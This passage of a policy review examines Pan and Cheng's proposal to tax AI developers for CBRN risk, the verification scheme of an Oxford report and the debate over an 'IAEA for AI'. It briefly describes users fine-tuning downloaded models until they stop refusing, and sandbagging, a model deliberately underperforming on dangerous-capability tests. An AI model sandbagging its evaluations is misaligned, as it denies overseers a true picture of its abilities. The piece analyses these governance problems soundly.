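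These two assessments are not independent of the Oxford report. Harack was its lead author, and Aaron Scher co-wrote both the report and the 2024 paper that MIRI summarizes. Their caution is still informative because both want verification to succeed.

MIRI also points out that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Even if the neutral data center were perfectly secure and every record were confirmed to be genuine, a dangerous model could still pass because the Verifier's tests had missed what it could do.

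## Where the nuclear model falls short: Pan and Cheng's article and the "IAEA for AI" debate

The Oxford report's scheme for checking AI training requires an operator with a data center that inspectors can visit. Three months earlier, Pan and Cheng had started from a case with no such operator, in which a developer has published a model for anyone to download and run.

### Cheap models on private computers

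Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese model that performed well, cost little to train and could run on local hardware. Its developer also published the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone could fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task).

Pan and Cheng conclude that nobody can reliably detect or prevent the misuse of AI models that run on users' own computers, or verify what people use them for. If someone asks a model on a company's servers for help in making a nerve agent, the company can block the answer, close the account and alert the police. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the company never learns of the request, and the user can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

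As evidence of the danger, they cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 could save a would-be weapon maker time by gathering public but hard-to-find information. They also cite exercises in which language models helped nonexperts identify pathogens suitable for an attack. Their wider list of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks includes cyberattacks on nuclear facilities and false information during a radiation emergency.

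Nuclear institutions are poorly placed to respond. IAEA safeguards bind governments, but private companies lead AI development. The agency has no mandate to monitor AI models and cannot update its guidance as fast as the models change. The main diplomatic forums are deadlocked or need consensus, and few of the diplomats there have technical knowledge of AI. Companies are racing to make better and cheaper models, and national regulators don't want to hold back a strategic industry.

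Pan and Cheng object only to relying on arms verification and safeguards against private misuse. They accept that these methods may still be adequate for weapons-related activities under government control.

### The evidence by 2026

The most capable models are still under central control after DeepSeek, because a company can restrict access to any model it keeps on its own servers. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which Pan co-wrote, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

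How much such restraint achieves depends on how soon a published model can do the same things. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that controlling a few leading companies will not prevent illicit work if published models are close enough behind to be used for it. Pan and Cheng's premise is therefore too sweeping for the newest models, but it may hold for each generation after a delay.

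The evidence on novices is also inconclusive. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2026 industry report that found several leading companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out their models helping novices develop chemical or biological weapons. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice could succeed.

The risk also differs greatly between weapons. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material and precision manufacturing, which a language model cannot supply. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 article on the Asilomar conference describes the fear of a terrorist "bomb in a cave" as legitimate, especially in biology, but warns against letting it dominate the subject. AI might help a technically advanced state that is stuck on one step more than it would help a terrorist. A single "CBRN risk" score for a model would hide these differences.

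### Putting a price on the risk

Pan and Cheng don't expect anyone to police every user, so they want to change what developers choose to build and publish. They treat the danger as an externality, a harm to third parties that a product's price doesn't reflect. For example, a factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream. Governments can correct this by charging the factory for its pollution, so that polluting less saves it money.

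The article adapts three policies from climate economics:

- A global tax on AI developers and consumers would depend on how much each product could contribute to CBRN risks. A developer could lower its tax by adding safety features or restricting access. The revenue could pay for the extra monitoring that AI makes necessary.
- Offsets would reduce what a developer owes if it helped to counter weapons proliferation, for example by funding research or building software that screens exports.
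- A club of responsible developers would receive tax credits and freer trade in chips. Companies that neglected the risk would face moderate export controls, and negligent countries would face tariffs. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate policy in 2015.

Pan and Cheng argue that the tax would place responsibility on the developer, who knows the model best and can control access to it. They don't expect a moderate tax to hold back innovation, since DeepSeek's methods had already cut the cost of language models by as much as 96 percent.

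### An invented example

Pan and Cheng give no formula for the tax. One simple version would charge a developer the expected cost of the harm its model might cause. The numbers below are invented.

A company wants to publish a model for free download. Evaluators estimate that this would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack costing $50 billion. The expected cost is $5 million a year, so the company owes $5 million in tax.

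The company could instead keep the model on its own servers and screen requests. The evaluators think this would reduce the added chance to 1 in 50,000, and the tax to $1 million, but screening and lost business would cost it $3.5 million. The company could also spend $1.2 million a year on software that helps customs officers find weapons materials. The evaluators value that contribution at $2 million and deduct this amount from the tax, which cannot fall below zero.

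| The company's choice | Tax | Other costs | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model | $5.0m | $0 | $5.0m |
| Keep it on company servers | $1.0m | $3.5m | $4.5m |
| Publish it and fund the customs software | $3.0m | $1.2m | $4.2m |
| Keep it on company servers and fund the software | $0 | $4.7m | $4.7m |

Without offsets, the tax works as Pan and Cheng intend, because keeping the model on company servers is cheaper than publishing it. With the offset, the company saves money by publishing the model and funding the software, although this raises the public's expected cost from $1 million to $3 million.

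Allowing companies to trade credits would change the result again. If the company kept the model on its servers, funded the software and sold the unused half of its credit for $1 million, its total cost would fall to $3.7 million, the lowest of all the options. Pan and Cheng note that carbon offsets can be traded this way, but they do not work out the rules for AI, which in this example determine whether the company publishes the model.

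### What could go wrong with the tax

The example assumes that evaluators know the odds. The tax should be $50 million if the added chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, but only $50,000 if it is 1 in a million. Pan and Cheng concede that these risks are not fully understood and may be hard to quantify exactly. The danger from a model depends heavily on who is using it and what else that person has access to, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does much the same harm whoever emits it. Governments might do better to sort models into a few broad risk classes, each with its own tax rate, than to pretend to measure the risk precisely.

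Collecting the tax would also require verification. Someone would have to know which models exist, test them and check that developers had delivered the safety features they promised. A developer might train its model to perform badly on dangerous questions during the tests, which is known as sandbagging. Pan and Cheng leave compliance monitoring for experts to study. Their approach does make the task smaller, because there are far fewer developers than people who download models.

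Developers could also move to countries that don't collect the tax. The club is meant to discourage this, but the article starts from the premise that good models have become cheap to train, and access to chips is a weak reward for a developer that needs few of them. A commercial developer that trains its models cheaply would still want chips to serve its customers and foreign markets to sell in. The club would therefore have more influence over a company like DeepSeek than over a small group that gives its models away.

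The hardest problem is that nobody can recall a published model. If a factory's pollution is worse than expected, a government can raise the tax to give the factory a reason to pollute less. Raising the tax on a model does nothing about the copies people already have. Evaluation would therefore have to come before publication, and for a sufficiently dangerous model a ban would be safer than a tax, because a rich company might just pay the tax.

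### Routes through the United Nations

Pan and Cheng propose Security Council Resolution 1540 as the legal starting point. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against the spread of CBRN weapons to nonstate groups, and it calls on governments to work with industry. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that these obligations extend to AI that could help such groups. Governments would then not have to negotiate a new treaty on the basic duty, though the resolution does not itself create a tax.

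The General Assembly would then set up a group of government experts to define AI's costs and benefits for CBRN security and study whether governments could price them. The group would also consider how controls might affect poorer countries' access to AI for peaceful uses.

Pan and Cheng also hoped that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty would urge states to report on their incentive schemes. That conference ended without a consensus document, and negotiators removed all language on AI from the draft, according to the Arms Control Association. The failure supports Pan and Cheng's complaint about consensus diplomacy, but a global tax would need agreement from many of the same governments.

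### How the article fits with the Oxford report

The article's tax targets private misuse, while the verification scheme of Harack and colleagues targets governments, so the two could work in sequence. A treaty might restrict the training of the most dangerous models, and a tax might then discourage companies from publishing permitted models that are still risky. This is an interpretation, as Pan does not appear to have explained publicly how the two texts fit together.

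One passage in the Oxford report supports it. The report suggests that strict control over model development could prevent the creation of models with strong CBRN capabilities. Control over training data might also allow developers to produce models that are verifiably safer to publish, although the report says it is unclear whether current methods can do this. In either case, checks at the data center would reduce the danger on private computers.

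The combination would still miss a dangerous model that someone trained secretly with very few chips. Inspectors looking for large computations might never find it, and its maker would be unlikely to pay a tax voluntarily.

### The "IAEA for AI" proposal

Pan and Cheng say that an approach based on nuclear verification or safeguards is no longer enough, and they cite "Governance of Superintelligence," which Sam Altman and others at OpenAI published in May 2023. It suggested that the world might need an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. Others have since proposed versions of this body. Most would set safety standards for advanced AI and check that developers followed them, and some would monitor chips as the IAEA monitors uranium.

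Objections came within weeks. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, an essay that Pan's own Center excerpted on its website, Stewart (2023) argued that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. In Stewart's view, everyone could see what nuclear weapons did, but nobody had established how AI might destroy the world. This objection is about timing, since states could reach such agreement later.

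Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, made an objection that would still apply after any such agreement. Nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is mostly software, which leaves no such trace and spreads easily, especially when developers publish it. Afina and Lewis preferred staged approval of AI products, like the US Food and Drug Administration's process for medicines, and an international body that assesses evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

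The Oxford report proposes monitoring chips as the solution. AI Frontiers questions whether chips can serve the purpose that uranium serves in nuclear monitoring. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, other countries may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. These problems are serious for a system meant to keep AI out of a country altogether. They matter less for an agreement that only has to detect very large training runs, and most for one that has to cover the cheap models that concern Pan and Cheng.

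Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, considers what happens after inspectors find a violation. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. In Iran's case, its findings led to sanctions and then to a deal in which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, two years after it took effect. The body that monitors chemical weapons suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stronger measures. Wasil still thinks international inspectors provide valuable information, but his cases show that major powers determine how countries respond to it.

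This would be a particular problem for AI. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would need to inspect the countries that lead in AI, above all the United States and China. Both can veto Security Council action. Without their continued consent, the agency could inspect only the countries that matter less.

### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

Some of the IAEA's methods might be usable without copying the institution. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) takes no side on an "IAEA for AI." She examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programs and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She judges them by their technical difficulty, the cooperation they would need, who would support them and how soon they could begin. She discusses three in detail.

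The most feasible option is a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item and estimates its relevance, then analysts keep or discard the item. A similar database for AI could track new models, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

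Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Some countries give the IAEA information they don't have to, such as details of trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks. They could add reports of misuse or the results of safety tests, but they would still choose what to disclose.

An inventory of hardware is the least feasible of the three. Nuclear facilities must give the IAEA an itemized list of their nuclear material, which the agency compares with what its inspectors find. Data center operators could similarly submit confidential lists of their chips and other equipment. Krawec gives an inventory a low feasibility rating because it would need a central body with the power to demand the information. Yet it comes closest to the chip declarations that the Oxford authors want as the basis for verification.

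Judging by the three ratings, tools are easiest to introduce when nobody has to submit to them. Even these tools could be useful together. The IAEA compares what countries report with what its inspectors measure and what it learns elsewhere, so a false statement may conflict with other evidence. Similarly, a public database could expose a company that left a known accident out of its voluntary report.

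### Who would do the checking?

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or an international body examines a country's activities itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary, usually a national regulator. An international organization might, for example, check whether a country has written agreed AI standards into its laws, as already happens with civil aviation standards. Countries could also send experts to assess each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering.

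The country doing the checking will usually prefer direct verification because it provides more reliable information, while the country being checked has reason to prefer indirect verification through an intermediary that can protect its secrets. The indirect method looks more natural for taxes on private companies, since national authorities already collect taxes and supervise firms, and an international body would check those authorities. Two rivals limiting military AI would probably want more direct verification.

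The Oxford authors take no position on which method is better, or on whether an international institution is desirable. They think an institution could help when three or more countries need complicated procedures, but that some agreements may not need one. The institution must be open enough for its members to trust it, without leaking the secrets they give it.

Pan does not appear to have endorsed or rejected an "IAEA for AI" by name. In their article, he and Cheng say the existing IAEA cannot monitor AI models, which is a different question from whether governments should create a new agency. They also encourage the IAEA to use AI in its own work and to consider setting up a scientific advisory board on AI.

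### Pan and the Asilomar Principles

In June 2026 Pan co-wrote *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* with four others (Berke, Herzog and colleagues 2026). The secretariat of the Center's April conference adopted the seven principles after the discussions there. The participants did not sign them individually, and nobody can attribute a particular principle to Pan. He also spoke on a panel at the conference.

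The principles call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and for high standards of evidence when inspectors use AI. Under the principle closest to Pan's earlier article, developers should assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model and support stronger oversight as risks increase. Companies' legal and financial obligations should also reflect the priority of preventing human extinction. Those obligations could include a tax, although the principle does not propose one.

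The principles do not call for an "IAEA for AI" either. In their accompanying article, Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum where AI developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The forum could draw on companies' knowledge of their own models, but it would have no power to inspect them. The organizers plan a second conference in April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research among the partners.

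### The UN Secretary-General's call

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was an early supporter of an AI agency similar to the IAEA, according to Afina and Lewis. In September 2026 he warned that isolated and unverifiable pauses in AI development would not solve the problem, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On November 23, at the end of a summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

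According to the UN News Service story *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. At the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that governments and AI companies had signed. His idea resembles Pan and Cheng's club, which would also use trade to reward responsible developers.

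The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of nuclear and aviation technology. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year goal. Governments have not decided whether international inspectors would examine AI companies directly or leave that to national regulators.
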